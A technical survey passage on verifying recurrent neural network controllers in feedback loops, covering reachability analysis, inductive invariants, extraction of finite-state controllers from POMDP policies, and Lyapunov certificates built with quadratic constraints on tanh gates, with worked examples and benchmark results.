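Boxes stay exact over time when $|A^k| = |A|^k$ for every $k$, as happens when all entries of $A$ are non-negative. For this plant, the condition fails at $k = 2$. A displacement of 1 carries over to the position two steps later, but it also causes a push that reduces that position by 0.5, leaving 0.5. Box propagation adds the two effects instead of subtracting the second from the first, which gives 1.5. The controller stabilises the plant through this cancellation, which the box discards.

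### Carrying the starting state along

The verifier can avoid this error by keeping a formula for the position in terms of the starting position, instead of a box. After 20 steps, the position equals $-0.0135$ times the starting position, so its range is $\pm 0.0135$. For a linear loop, the verifier gets exact ranges at any horizon by multiplying the matrices first and taking absolute values only at the end.

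Researchers on neural-network control call the two procedures concrete and symbolic reachability. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) lists the accumulation of error over many steps as an open challenge and suggests computing sets for $n$ steps at once. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains why this also helps when the computation runs backwards from a target set. However, handling many steps at once makes the computation larger, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the key challenge with the symbolic approach.

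Gates complicate the formula because the verifier has to replace each one with a linear expression plus an error term. Suppose, for illustration, that the command in the example carries an unknown error of up to 0.05 either way at every step. This is comparable to the $\tanh$ bounds in the previous section, where the two lines were up to 0.1 apart. The loop damps each error like any other disturbance. The largest possible contributions add up to an uncertainty of 0.67 in the position after 20 steps, and the total levels off near 0.68 however long the run, instead of exploding. This bound is still about fifty times wider than the true range.

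That calculation is too optimistic because the errors do not stay fixed. For small $r$, the closest pair of parallel lines around $\tanh$ on the range from $-r$ to $r$ is about $r^3/6$ apart, so doubling the range makes the gap about eight times as wide. Loose bounds at one step widen the ranges at the next, which makes the bounds on the gates even looser. The errors can shrink away along with the states if the starting set is small, but with a larger set, the errors at each step can make those at the next step larger.

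An LSTM limits part of this growth because its hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, as do JANET's cells if they start there. But once the verifier's bounds cover that whole range, they give no information about the memory, and the verifier must allow for any command the network could give. For the double integrator, commands between $-U$ and $U$ can move the mass by up to $U k(k-1)/2$ in $k$ steps, which is $190\,U$ after 20 steps.

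In experiments on classifiers, verifiers certified fewer images as the number of steps grew. When Lin and colleagues cut the digits into seven strips instead of four, DeepPrism certified 30 percentage points fewer images, and the share certified by RNN-Guard, a verifier from 2023, fell from 40% to 7%. Splitting also helps less as sequences lengthen. Lin and Hong tested a plain recurrent network with 64 $\tanh$ units and found that a fixed budget of splits turned 30 of 50 failed proofs into successes at 8 steps, 15 at 12 steps, 11 at 24 and 4 at 32. These networks were not connected to a plant, which could damp or amplify the errors.

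### Exact sets for a recurrent loop

A verifier can also avoid approximation, but this takes more computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* does this for the two-cart system described earlier. It represents each reachable set as a hybrid zonotope, a set defined by continuous variables between −1 and 1, binary variables that are either −1 or 1, and linear equations relating them. The binary variables let one hybrid zonotope describe many separate pieces, so it can record exactly which branch each ReLU took.

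The method never builds one large feedforward network, and in that sense it works "without requiring unrolling", as the paper says. But its algorithm loops over the time steps, and the description of the set grows as it does. Each ReLU whose input range includes zero adds four continuous variables, one binary switch and three equations. For the two carts, the running total of such ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at the second to fifth time steps, so the last set needs nine switches, with up to 512 combinations. If the total kept rising by two per step, a horizon of 100 steps would need about 200 switches. Checking safety over $T$ steps takes $T-1$ mixed-integer programs, one for each set after the first.

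To limit this growth, the user can set a maximum number of switches. The method ranks the ReLUs across all layers and steps by the area of the triangle that would replace each one's exact graph. It keeps those with the largest areas exact and relaxes the rest. With two switches instead of nine, the sets for the carts were visibly larger. The limit doesn't stop the continuous numbers and equations from accumulating. The paper reports no run times, so its evidence on scale is limited to 12 memory units and five time steps.

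### All the steps in one graph

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, accept approximation but bound the whole multi-step system jointly. Their interface, RAIL, puts linear bounds above and below each nonlinear function in the plant's equations, so that bounds propagate through the plant as they do through the network. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, runs on a graph with one copy of the plant and controller per step. It first computes boxes step by step. If a box fails the requirement, CLIPPER substitutes backwards from that step to the starting state in a single pass, which preserves the correlations that the boxes lost.

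If the result is still too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of a state variable and analyzes each piece separately. It can do this at any step, whereas the usual method splits only the starting set. When both methods used 96 pieces, splitting at later steps as well gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume on two test systems.

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, using a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. Four of the requirements were false, and for those CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. The table lists the eight requirements that hold, with times in seconds for CLIPPER and CORA, the strongest other tool in the comparison.

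| System | State variables | Steps | Hidden layers | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 ReLU | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 ReLU | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 3.5 | no proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 ReLU | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 ReLU | 105.5 | 7.4 |
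| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 ReLU | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 tanh | no proof | no proof |

Completing fifty steps in half a second is strong evidence against the claim that unrolling is impractical beyond short horizons. On the unicycle, an earlier solver that writes the whole horizon as one mixed-integer program needed 3,941 seconds, about fifty times as long as CLIPPER. But CLIPPER is still subject to the wrapping effect because it reports each reachable set as an axis-aligned box. Akinwande and colleagues say this is probably why CORA, whose sets can rotate, was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the reachable set rotates as the vehicle steers.

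In a test with an image-based controller that has to brake a car before it hits an obstacle, analysing more steps jointly proved more starting states safe but soon became impractical. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) compromised by unrolling $m$ steps at a time, covering the result with grid cells and starting again from those. Of 10,000 cells of starting states, this proved none safe with $m=1$, 384 with $m=2$ and 2,669 with $m=3$, the largest value they could manage. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, but 1,105 needed only a calculation of braking distance that ignores the network, and joint bounds over several steps settled only nine.

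None of these controllers has memory, though not all receive the plant's full state. The cruise-control network, for example, receives its own car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed, but neither car's acceleration. In principle, CLIPPER could treat an LSTM's memory as additional state variables. Shen's loop with ten JANET cells would then have twelve variables, as many as the quadrotor that no tool could handle. A standard LSTM with 128 units controlling the double integrator would have 258 variables. The box pass, which runs the algorithm twice per variable, would need 516 runs at every step.

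With an LSTM, more of the error would probably also come from the controller. On the competition problems, CLIPPER never split a neuron, because most of the looseness came from the plant. Only seven of the unicycle controller's 500 ReLUs had an input range that included zero in the first pass of boxes, and a ReLU whose input keeps one sign adds no error. An LSTM's gates are curved everywhere, so each adds some error at every step.

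### The step after the last

Faster tools can verify longer horizons, but a proof over a fixed horizon doesn't cover the steps after it. A finite computation can sometimes cover all later steps, if the reachable set returns inside one that the verifier has already examined. For example, if the braked double integrator starts with all three numbers between −1 and 1, its exact reachable set first spreads, to positions as far out as 3.95 at the fourth step, but at the ninth step it lies wholly inside the starting cube. Every later state then belongs to a set from the first nine steps, so the position never exceeds 3.95. The step-by-step boxes only grow, so they never fit inside an earlier one. Cai and colleagues include such a check in their procedure, which stops when the reachable set has settled into an invariant set or after a fixed number of steps.

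The safety conditions for hybrid zonotopes and for CLIPPER include no such check and cover only the chosen horizon. For example, CLIPPER's cruise-control proof covers the first five seconds after the car ahead brakes and does not rule out a collision after that.

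## Inductive invariants and extracted finite-state controllers

A network verifier can cover every future step by using an inductive invariant, a tool from software verification for loops that may run any number of times. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds before the first pass through the loop and that every pass preserves. Checking that it is preserved only requires analyzing a single pass. One step of a recurrent network is a feedforward computation, so an existing network verifier can do this check.

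### Bounds in place of the loop

Jacoby and colleagues built their alternative to unrolling on this idea. One of their examples is a single ReLU unit that adds each input to its memory:

$$m_{t+1} = \max(0,\ m_t + x_t), \qquad m_1 = 0.$$

The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the unit's value stays below 16 for five steps. Guess that $m_t \le 3(t-1)$. The proof has three parts:

1. At the first step, both the memory and the bound are 0, so the bound holds.
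2. If $m_t \le 3(t-1)$, then $m_{t+1} \le 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the bound for the next step.
3. For $t \le 5$ the memory is at most 12, so the unit's new value is at most 15.

The last two parts are queries for a feedforward verifier, which treats $m$ and $t$ as extra inputs that can take any values the bound allows. The network it checks is therefore the size of one copy of the original plus one input for $t$, whatever the horizon.

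The method finds the slope by binary search over a very wide range. If a step can break the bound, the slope is too small, and if the bound holds but doesn't prove the claim, the slope is too large. The search stops when the method proves the claim or exhausts the range.

On the small speaker-recognition network used to compare unrolling with invariants, both methods proved every query over shorter horizons and differed only in running time. At 180 steps, only the invariant method produced a result within a day.

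But the bounds can be very loose. Suppose the unit keeps only half its memory at each step, so that $m_{t+1} = \max(0,\ 0.5m_t + x_t)$. Its value never exceeds 6, because $0.5 \cdot 6 + 3 = 6$. A bound of the form $\alpha(t-1)$ starts at zero, and a single input can raise the memory to 3, so $\alpha$ must be at least 3 and the bound at step 100 is at least 297. The constant bound $m \le 6$ is an inductive invariant for all time, but the search only covers bounds that grow from zero. Because these bounds depend on $t$, each query includes a last step. The proof therefore still covers a fixed horizon, although the computation it needs depends much less on the horizon's length.

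Layers with several units are harder because each unit's bound depends on the others. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0, m_1 + m_2 - x)$, and the best bound on $m_2$ is $3(t-1)$. A bound $\alpha(t-1)$ on $m_1$ carries over to the next step only if $3 + \alpha(t-1) + 3(t-1) \le \alpha t$, which means $\alpha \ge 3t$. The slope must therefore grow with the horizon, which loosens the bound even at early steps. Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program to choose all the slopes in a layer together.

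The experiments used six networks of about 220 neurons each. Most of these neurons were in layers without memory. The task was the same as in the comparison with unrolling, and it used 25 random inputs that stayed constant over time apart from the perturbation. The table shows how many of the 25 proofs succeeded.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
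| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over all horizons from 2 to 20 steps, the method proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries and left the rest undecided. A single layer of eight units was already too large beyond two steps, and Shen's controller for the double integrator had ten cells. The implementation handles only ReLU networks, and Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs to future work.

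### Invariants for a controller and its plant

An invariant for a control loop has to include the plant's state as well as the controller's memory. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first algorithm for proving that a plant controlled by a recurrent ReLU network stays safe forever. The algorithm computes a set that contains every command the network could give while all its measurements come from safe states. A solver then checks whether any safe state, combined with any command in that set, can lead to an unsafe state. If none can, the set of safe states is itself an invariant.

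This condition is too strict for many plants. For the double integrator, let the safe set contain positions between −1 and 1 and speeds up to 0.1. A mass at position 1 moving right at 0.1 leaves the set at the next step whatever the controller does, because a push changes the velocity before it changes the position. The check therefore fails for every controller, even one that keeps the mass safe from all the starting states that matter. Hosseini and Lomuscio's paper is a short abstract without experiments, so it doesn't show how often the check succeeds.

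Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, searched for other invariants and allowed more kinds of requirement. They used linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on infinite runs. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", and users can nest them, for example to require that a robot eventually reaches its target and then always stays there. For piecewise-linear systems, an algorithm can settle any requirement with a fixed deadline. Hosseini and colleagues proved that no algorithm can settle every requirement without one, so they combined several partial methods:

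| Requirement | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Find an inductive invariant inside the safe set | Find a path to an unsafe state |
| Eventually reaches the goal | Show that every path gets there within $k$ steps | Find a lasso, or an invariant that avoids the goal |

A lasso is a path that avoids the goal and then returns to a closed-loop state it has visited before, with the same memory contents, so the system can repeat the cycle forever. The published algorithm tests only whether the set of states possible at one time overlaps the set possible at an earlier time, which is a weaker condition. For $x^+ = x + 1$, with $x$ starting anywhere between 0 and 1, the sets at times 0 and 1 share the value 1, yet every path eventually passes 100. A valid refutation must show that a single path visits the same state at both times.

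The search for invariants works in two directions. The outward search computes the reachable sets from the starting states until a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. The inward search starts from all conceivable closed-loop states and computes where they can be after one step, two steps and so on. If all the states that the inward search finds possible after $k$ steps are safe, and the first $k$ reachable sets from the starting states are also safe, the system is safe forever.

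Whether the outward or inward search works depends on the system. For example, suppose the memory $m^+ = 0.5m + y$ starts at zero and receives inputs $y$ between −1 and 1, and the claim to prove is that $m$ stays between −3 and 3. The outward search computes the ranges $\pm1$, $\pm1.5$, $\pm1.75$ and so on, each slightly larger than the last, so none fits inside an earlier one. If the memory is limited to values between −10 and 10, the inward search computes $\pm6$, $\pm4$ and $\pm3$, which completes the proof in three steps. The outward search succeeds for the braked double integrator, because its reachable set returns inside its starting cube. The inward search never ends for that system if positions and speeds are unlimited, because one step maps the whole space onto itself.

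### Making the exact search faster

Each of these searches needs sets or paths over several steps, so the amount of computation again grows with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues first propagate boxes, which is fast, and call a mixed-integer solver only if the boxes are inconclusive. If the boxes show that a ReLU's input always has the same sign, the solver no longer has to consider two cases for that ReLU. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

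One of their examples is a small network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1:

$$z^+ = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_2 - x_1) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + z\big), \qquad z = 0 \text{ at the start}.$$

The boxes allow $z$ to reach 1, 2 and 3 at the first three steps. But they also show that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the solver can replace the second inner ReLU with $x_1 + x_2$. The simplified expression shows that the inputs never add anything positive to $z$, so $z$ stays at zero forever.

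The largest direct comparison used a simulated lunar lander whose controller had two recurrent layers of 32 ReLUs. The lander's tilt had to be below a limit at a given step. For five steps, Akintunde and colleagues' tool took 7,972 to 8,649 seconds, depending on the tilt limit. The 2023 encoding, which reuses the memory variables from the previous step, took 78 to 84 seconds, and the new method took 50 to 56. For ten steps, Akintunde and colleagues' tool exceeded its time limit of 10,000 seconds, while the 2023 encoding took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds and the new method took 396 to 553. Reusing the memory variables brought a far larger gain than adaptive splitting.

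Hosseini and colleagues tested infinite-horizon verification on a cart that has to balance a pole. The controller received the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. The pole had to stay within a given angle, and the cart within a distance of 1 from the centre, forever. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 ReLUs met this requirement for all four angle limits tested, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A network with one layer of 16 failed for all four, and the verifier refuted each claim in less than 3 seconds. With one layer of 32, two of the four checks ran out of time.

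The cart-pole proofs cover all future steps of a partially observed loop with memory. However, every run started with the cart at the centre and the pole upright, so the proofs don't cover recovery from a tilt. As with Akintunde and colleagues' pendulum, they apply only to an approximation of the plant.

Verifying that a pendulum would eventually swing upright was harder. For a network with two layers of 10 ReLUs, one check took 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. Boxes alone settled none of the checks for any network.

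If the search finds no invariant within the chosen number of steps, the verifier returns "unknown". The controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the search has not found a proof. More steps can help, but no fixed number is enough for every system. The formulation allows LSTMs in principle, but all the recurrent networks tested used ReLUs. For an LSTM, the solver would need piecewise-linear approximations of the gates and their products. A Lyapunov function $V$ avoids this search through reachable sets because every set $V \le \rho$ on which $V$ decreases is already an invariant.

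### Replacing the network with a finite table

Another way to get a proof for all time is to replace the network's continuous memory with a finite one. A finite-state controller has a fixed list of memory nodes and a table that gives, for each node and observation, the probabilities of the possible actions and of the next node. The plant must be finite too, and the standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has finitely many states, random transitions that depend on the action, and observations that may be the same in several states.

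Together they form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let $p(s, n)$ be the probability of ever reaching the goal from plant state $s$ and memory node $n$. It equals 1 at the goal and 0 where the goal is out of reach, and everywhere else it satisfies

$$p(s,n) = \sum_{a,\,s',\,n'} \delta(a \mid n, z)\; \eta(n' \mid n, z)\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; p(s', n').$$

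Here $z$ is the observation in state $s$, $\delta$ gives the probability of each action, $\eta$ the probability of each next node, and $T$ the probability of each next plant state. The equations are linear, with one unknown per pair of state and node. A model checker solves them, and the result is not limited to a finite horizon.

The difficulty is finding a good table. Carr and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM and used its outputs to fill in the action probabilities, but designed the memory updates by hand. For example, the controller might move to a new node whenever an observation repeats. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extracted the memory from the network as well. They inserted a small network that compresses the hidden state to $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which gives at most $3^B$ nodes. They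 then ran the modified network in simulation and recorded which node followed which.

In the worked example, three states give the same observation, "blue", and the controller must reach a fourth state with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node that always chooses "up" succeeds with probability only 1/3. The model checker identifies the pairs of state and node responsible for the failure, and the method measures how random the controller's choices are there. Highly random choices suggest that the network has not learned what to do, so the method retrains it on runs that start in those states and follow a policy with access to the full state. In this example, the choice is not random, so the method adds memory instead. With two nodes, the controller can alternate between "up" and "down", and it meets the requirement.

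On a navigation task with 160,000 states and a moving obstacle, the extracted controller had nine nodes and reached its target without collision with probability 0.98. The whole procedure took 8,173 seconds, whereas an established POMDP solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Automatic extraction also found much better memory structures than the earlier handmade rules, lowering the expected cost on a 625-state grid from 531 to 35 with fewer nodes. Carr and colleagues' description of their results as within 2% of the optimum holds only for some of the small problems. In a maze with 23 states, the expected cost was 13.29, about 10% above a conventional solver's 12.04.

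### The guarantee belongs to the table

The model checker examines only the table, not the network. The table is built from a finite number of simulated runs and merges many different memory contents into one node, so the network may act differently after some histories. Carr and colleagues (2019) state that the guarantees do not carry over directly to the network. According to *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), a recurrent policy's expected performance can only be estimated by simulation, while a finite-state controller's can be computed from the model. Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying the table and using the network only to find it.

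This is worthwhile if the table performs about as well as the network. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* on seven problems with up to 520,000 states. Their extraction method lets the user choose the number of nodes directly, which avoids the $3^B$ growth. In the largest problem, which involved drones, the network reached the goal in 61% of simulated runs. A three-node table had a 58% computed probability of reaching it, against 40% for a leading conventional solver. That solver did better on one of the smaller problems.

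Extraction lost more performance when one controller had to handle thousands of variants of a problem. In one such family of problems, the performance gap between the network and the extracted table widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the extracted model keep continuous memory, it matched the network's performance, so the loss came from the limit on memory rather than from poor training.

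A failed extraction is as inconclusive as a failed search for an invariant, because every method for finding such policies must sometimes fail (*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023). The approach also needs finitely many plant states and observations. For the double integrator, an engineer would have to divide positions and velocities into cells, then bound the error this introduces before any guarantee could apply to the real mass.

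*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent policies as an open challenge. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* analyzes the original network but provides statistical estimates instead of proofs. For a given plant state, its method samples memory contents, discards those that a trained classifier labels as impossible, and counts how often the network then chooses an unsafe action. On an 8-by-8 grid navigation task, networks with eight LSTM-like gated units chose unsafe actions for about 13% of the feasible memory contents, with an error margin of about one percentage point at 99% confidence. Without the classifier, the estimate was 21%, because many of the sampled contents could never occur. The estimate took a fraction of a second, but any finite sample can miss a rare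 failure.

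## Lyapunov certificates with bounds on the gates

In control theory, a recurrent network is a dynamic compensator with an unusual update rule, and Shen proposed analyzing it as one. This requires finding a Lyapunov function $V$ of the closed-loop state $s$, and a level $\rho$, such that $V(s^+) < V(s)$ at every nonzero state with $V(s) \le \rho$. The inequality compares only one step with the next, so a single proof covers all future steps. Loose bounds on the gates still weaken the proof, but the looseness can't compound over time because the proof never propagates a set of states from one step to the next.

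The inequality is hard to verify because it must hold at infinitely many states and the gates make $V(s^+)$ a complicated function. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron. Practical methods therefore replace each gate with simple bounds and look for a $V$ that decreases under every behaviour the bounds allow.

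### A proof with one multiplier

Shen's teaching example, $x^+ = (x + \tanh x)/3$, is simple enough to do by hand. Write $f$ for $\tanh x$, and keep only the fact that $f$ lies between 0 and $x$:

$$(f - x)\,f \le 0.$$

This is a quadratic constraint, meaning a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of the function satisfies. It is also called a sector condition because the pairs it allows fill the sector between the horizontal axis and the line $f = x$.

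With $V = Px^2$, we have to prove that $Px^2 - \tfrac{P}{9}(x+f)^2$ is positive. That is false for arbitrary $x$ and $f$. For example, $x = 0$ and $f = 1$ give $-P/9$. But we need it only for pairs in the sector, and the S-procedure lets us use that restriction. It is enough to find a number $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$Px^2 - \tfrac{P}{9}(x+f)^2 + \lambda\,(f-x)\,f > 0 \quad \text{for all } (x, f) \ne (0,0).$$

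Inside the sector, the term with $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so the other two terms must have a positive sum. For $P = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the left-hand side is

$$\tfrac{32}{9}x^2 - \tfrac{17}{9}xf + \tfrac{5}{9}f^2 \;=\; \tfrac59\,(f - 1.7x)^2 + 1.95\,x^2,$$

which is zero only when $x$ and $f$ are both zero. This proves convergence from every starting point. The choice of multiplier isn't delicate, since with $P = 4$ any $\lambda$ between about 0.60 and 11.84 works.

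The sector is not a convex set, but the search for a proof is convex. The inequality has to hold for all $x$ and $f$, so these are not unknowns that the solver chooses. The unknowns are $P$ and $\lambda$, and they enter linearly. The inequality holds exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac{8}{9}P & -\tfrac{1}{9}P - \tfrac12\lambda \\ -\tfrac{1}{9}P - \tfrac12\lambda & \lambda - \tfrac{1}{9}P \end{bmatrix}$$

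is positive definite. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and a semidefinite program can search for values that satisfy it. With several quadratic constraints, the S-procedure uses one multiplier for each. Gu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a plant and its recurrent controller together, in a form they can enforce during training.

The proof doesn't use the formula for $\tanh$, so it applies to every function in the sector, including one that changes from step to step. This makes the method conservative, because a single function within the bounds that makes the system unstable rules out a certificate for all of them.

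### Polynomials and bounded regions

Two things complicate extending this example to an LSTM. JANET multiplies gate outputs by memory cells, so $V(s^+)$ has degree four even when $V$ is quadratic. Most loops also converge from only part of the state space, so we have to restrict the proof to a region.

Sum-of-squares programming deals with the higher degree. Checking whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares obviously never is. To look for such a sum, we write the polynomial as $m^\top Q\, m$, where $m$ is a vector of monomials, and search for a positive semidefinite matrix $Q$. For $x^4 - x^2 + 1$ with $m = (1, x, x^2)$, the possible matrices are

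$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & q \\ 0 & -1-2q & 0 \\ q & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Every value of $q$ gives the same polynomial, but $Q$ is positive semidefinite only when $q$ is between $-1$ and $-\tfrac12$. Choosing $q = -1$ gives the sum of squares $(1-x^2)^2 + x^2$. A semidefinite program searches for a suitable $q$ automatically, even when some of the polynomial's coefficients are unknown.

The S-procedure can also restrict the proof to a region, and its multipliers can themselves be sums of squares. The system $x^+ = x^3$, whose region of attraction is the open interval from −1 to 1, shows how. With $V = x^2$, we want $x^2 - x^6$ to be positive wherever $0 < x^2 \le \rho$. Using the multiplier $x^4 + x^2$, we get

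$$x^2 - x^6 + (x^4 + x^2)(x^2 - \rho) = (1-\rho)(x^2 + x^4).$$

For every $\rho$ below 1, the right-hand side is a sum of squares and positive away from zero. Inside the region, the term with the multiplier is zero or negative, so $V$ must decrease. Together, the certificates recover the whole region of attraction, which is unusual because the S-procedure and the sum-of-squares condition are sufficient but not necessary.

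### Four constraints on a gate

The sector condition alone describes $\tanh$ poorly. At an input of 0.75, it allows any output between 0 and 0.75, and at an input of 5, any output between 0 and 5. Shen's Method I combines four quadratic constraints on the input $a$ and output $b = \tanh a$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(b - a)\,b &\le 0 && \text{(sector)}\\
(b+1)(b-1) &\le 0 && \text{(saturation)}\\
(b - \beta)(b - a - \alpha) &\le 0 && \text{(sector shifted up)}\\
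(b + \beta)(b - a + \alpha) &\le 0 && \text{(sector shifted down)}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\alpha = \beta - \operatorname{artanh}\beta$. The saturation constraint keeps the output between −1 and 1. To see where the shifted sectors come from, take the point on the curve where the output equals $\beta$ and call its input $a_0 = \operatorname{artanh}\beta$. Then $b - a - \alpha$ equals $(b-\beta) - (a - a_0)$, and the third constraint becomes

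$$(b-\beta)\big((b-\beta) - (a-a_0)\big) \le 0.$$

This is the original sector condition with its corner moved from the origin to $(a_0, \beta)$. It holds because the slope of $\tanh$ is always between 0 and 1, so the line from that point to any other point on the curve also has a slope in that range. The fourth constraint is the same condition at the mirror-image point.

Shen chose $\beta = 0.77$, which gives $a_0 \approx 1.02$ and $\alpha \approx -0.25$. At an input of 0.75, the third constraint requires the output to be between 0.50 and 0.77, and the ordinary sector lowers the upper limit to 0.75.

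| Input | Outputs allowed by the sector alone | Outputs allowed by all four constraints | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.462 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.635 |
| 1.02 | 0 to 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.77 to 1 | 0.964 |

The shifted sectors help a great deal at moderate inputs and fix the output exactly at $a_0$. They add nothing for inputs between −0.25 and 0.25, which becomes important below. The example in Detailleur and colleagues' review of current sum-of-squares methods still uses a simpler description of $\tanh$, with only the ordinary sector and the limits at −1 and 1.

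These constraints hold for any odd function that has values between −1 and 1, has a slope between 0 and 1, and reaches $\beta$, provided $\alpha$ is recalculated from the input at which it does so. Shen says that they hold for any odd, bounded function, but $-\tanh a$ is a counterexample. At $a = 1$ its output is −0.76, and the sector condition fails because $(-1.76)(-0.76)$ is positive. The friction model that Shen gives as a further application meets the slope condition after rescaling, since the friction force matches the applied force up to a limit and then stays constant.

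Other papers state the slope condition explicitly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* expresses it as a quadratic constraint on any two inputs and their outputs. The shifted sectors are the special case in which one input is fixed at $\pm a_0$. For the ordinary sector, *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes an increasing function through the origin, with slope 1 there and at most 1 elsewhere.

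### Constraints that link time steps

The four constraints are static, since each applies to a gate's input and output at a single moment. An integral quadratic constraint applies to whole signals. In the version used by Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, a linear filter receives the input and output of the nonlinear part and produces a signal $r(k)$ that satisfies

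$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} r(k)^\top M\, r(k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } N \ge 0.$$

Individual terms may be negative as long as the running total never is. A static constraint is the special case in which every term is non-negative.

To use such a constraint in a stability proof, we add up the one-step inequalities from time 0 to $N$. The constraint's running total is non-negative, so we can drop it and conclude that $V$ at time $N+1$ is at most its initial value minus a positive multiple of the summed squared distances from the target. That sum must therefore stay finite as $N$ grows, so the state converges. Yin and colleagues use a constraint of this type to relate each activation's values at successive steps through its slope. This tightens the bounds, but the filter adds one state to the analysis for every activation.

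Shen's integral constraint uses the product of a gate's input and output. For the scalar system $a^+ = \tanh a$, let $V(a) = a\tanh a$, which is positive away from zero. Its change over one step is

$$\tanh(a)\,\big(\tanh(a^+) - a\big) \;\le\; \tanh(a)\,\big(\tanh(a) - a\big) \;<\; 0 \qquad (a \ne 0).$$

The first inequality holds because $\tanh(a^+)$ is no further from zero than $a^+$, which equals $\tanh a$.

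The same idea extends to a gate whose input is $z$. Since $z\tanh z$ is never negative, the Lyapunov function $V$ can include a positive multiple of it. At the next step, $z^+\tanh z^+$ is at most $(z^+)^2$, and JANET's update makes $z^+$ a polynomial in the current state and gate outputs. The condition that $V$ decreases therefore stays polynomial, even though $V$ now contains a $\tanh$.

### Searching for the function and its region

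The $\tanh$ terms are still the only parts of the closed loop that are not polynomial. Shen replaces each one with a new variable $\tau_i$ and at first treats it as independent of the state. This makes the dynamics polynomial in $s$ and $\tau$ but discards everything known about the gates, which the constraints then partly restore. The double integrator with ten JANET cells has twelve states, twenty gate outputs and eighty static constraints.

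Write $q_i$ for the left-hand sides of the static constraints, which are never positive for true gate outputs. The program maximises $\rho$ subject to

$$V(s) - V(s^+) + \sum_i l_i\, q_i(s, \tau) + m\,\big(V(s) - \rho\big) \ \text{ being a sum of squares,}$$

where the multipliers $l_i$ and $m$ are themselves sums of squares. At any state with $V(s) \le \rho$, all the added terms are zero or negative, so $V(s) - V(s^+)$ cannot be negative. To prove convergence rather than just that $V$ never rises, the decrease also has to be strict, which a small positive term such as $\varepsilon \|s\|^2$ can ensure. The user must fix the scale of $V$ as well, since doubling both $V$ and $\rho$ leaves the region unchanged.

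The unknown $m$ multiplies the unknowns $V$ and $\rho$, so the full problem is not convex. Shen instead alternates between convex problems, first keeping $V$ fixed and searching for multipliers at different values of $\rho$, then keeping the multipliers fixed and searching for a better $V$. The first guess for $V$ usually comes from linearising the system at its target, but the linear model may be accurate only very close to the target. Each round's solution also lies at the edge of the feasible set, and Shen warns that this makes the next round numerically harder.

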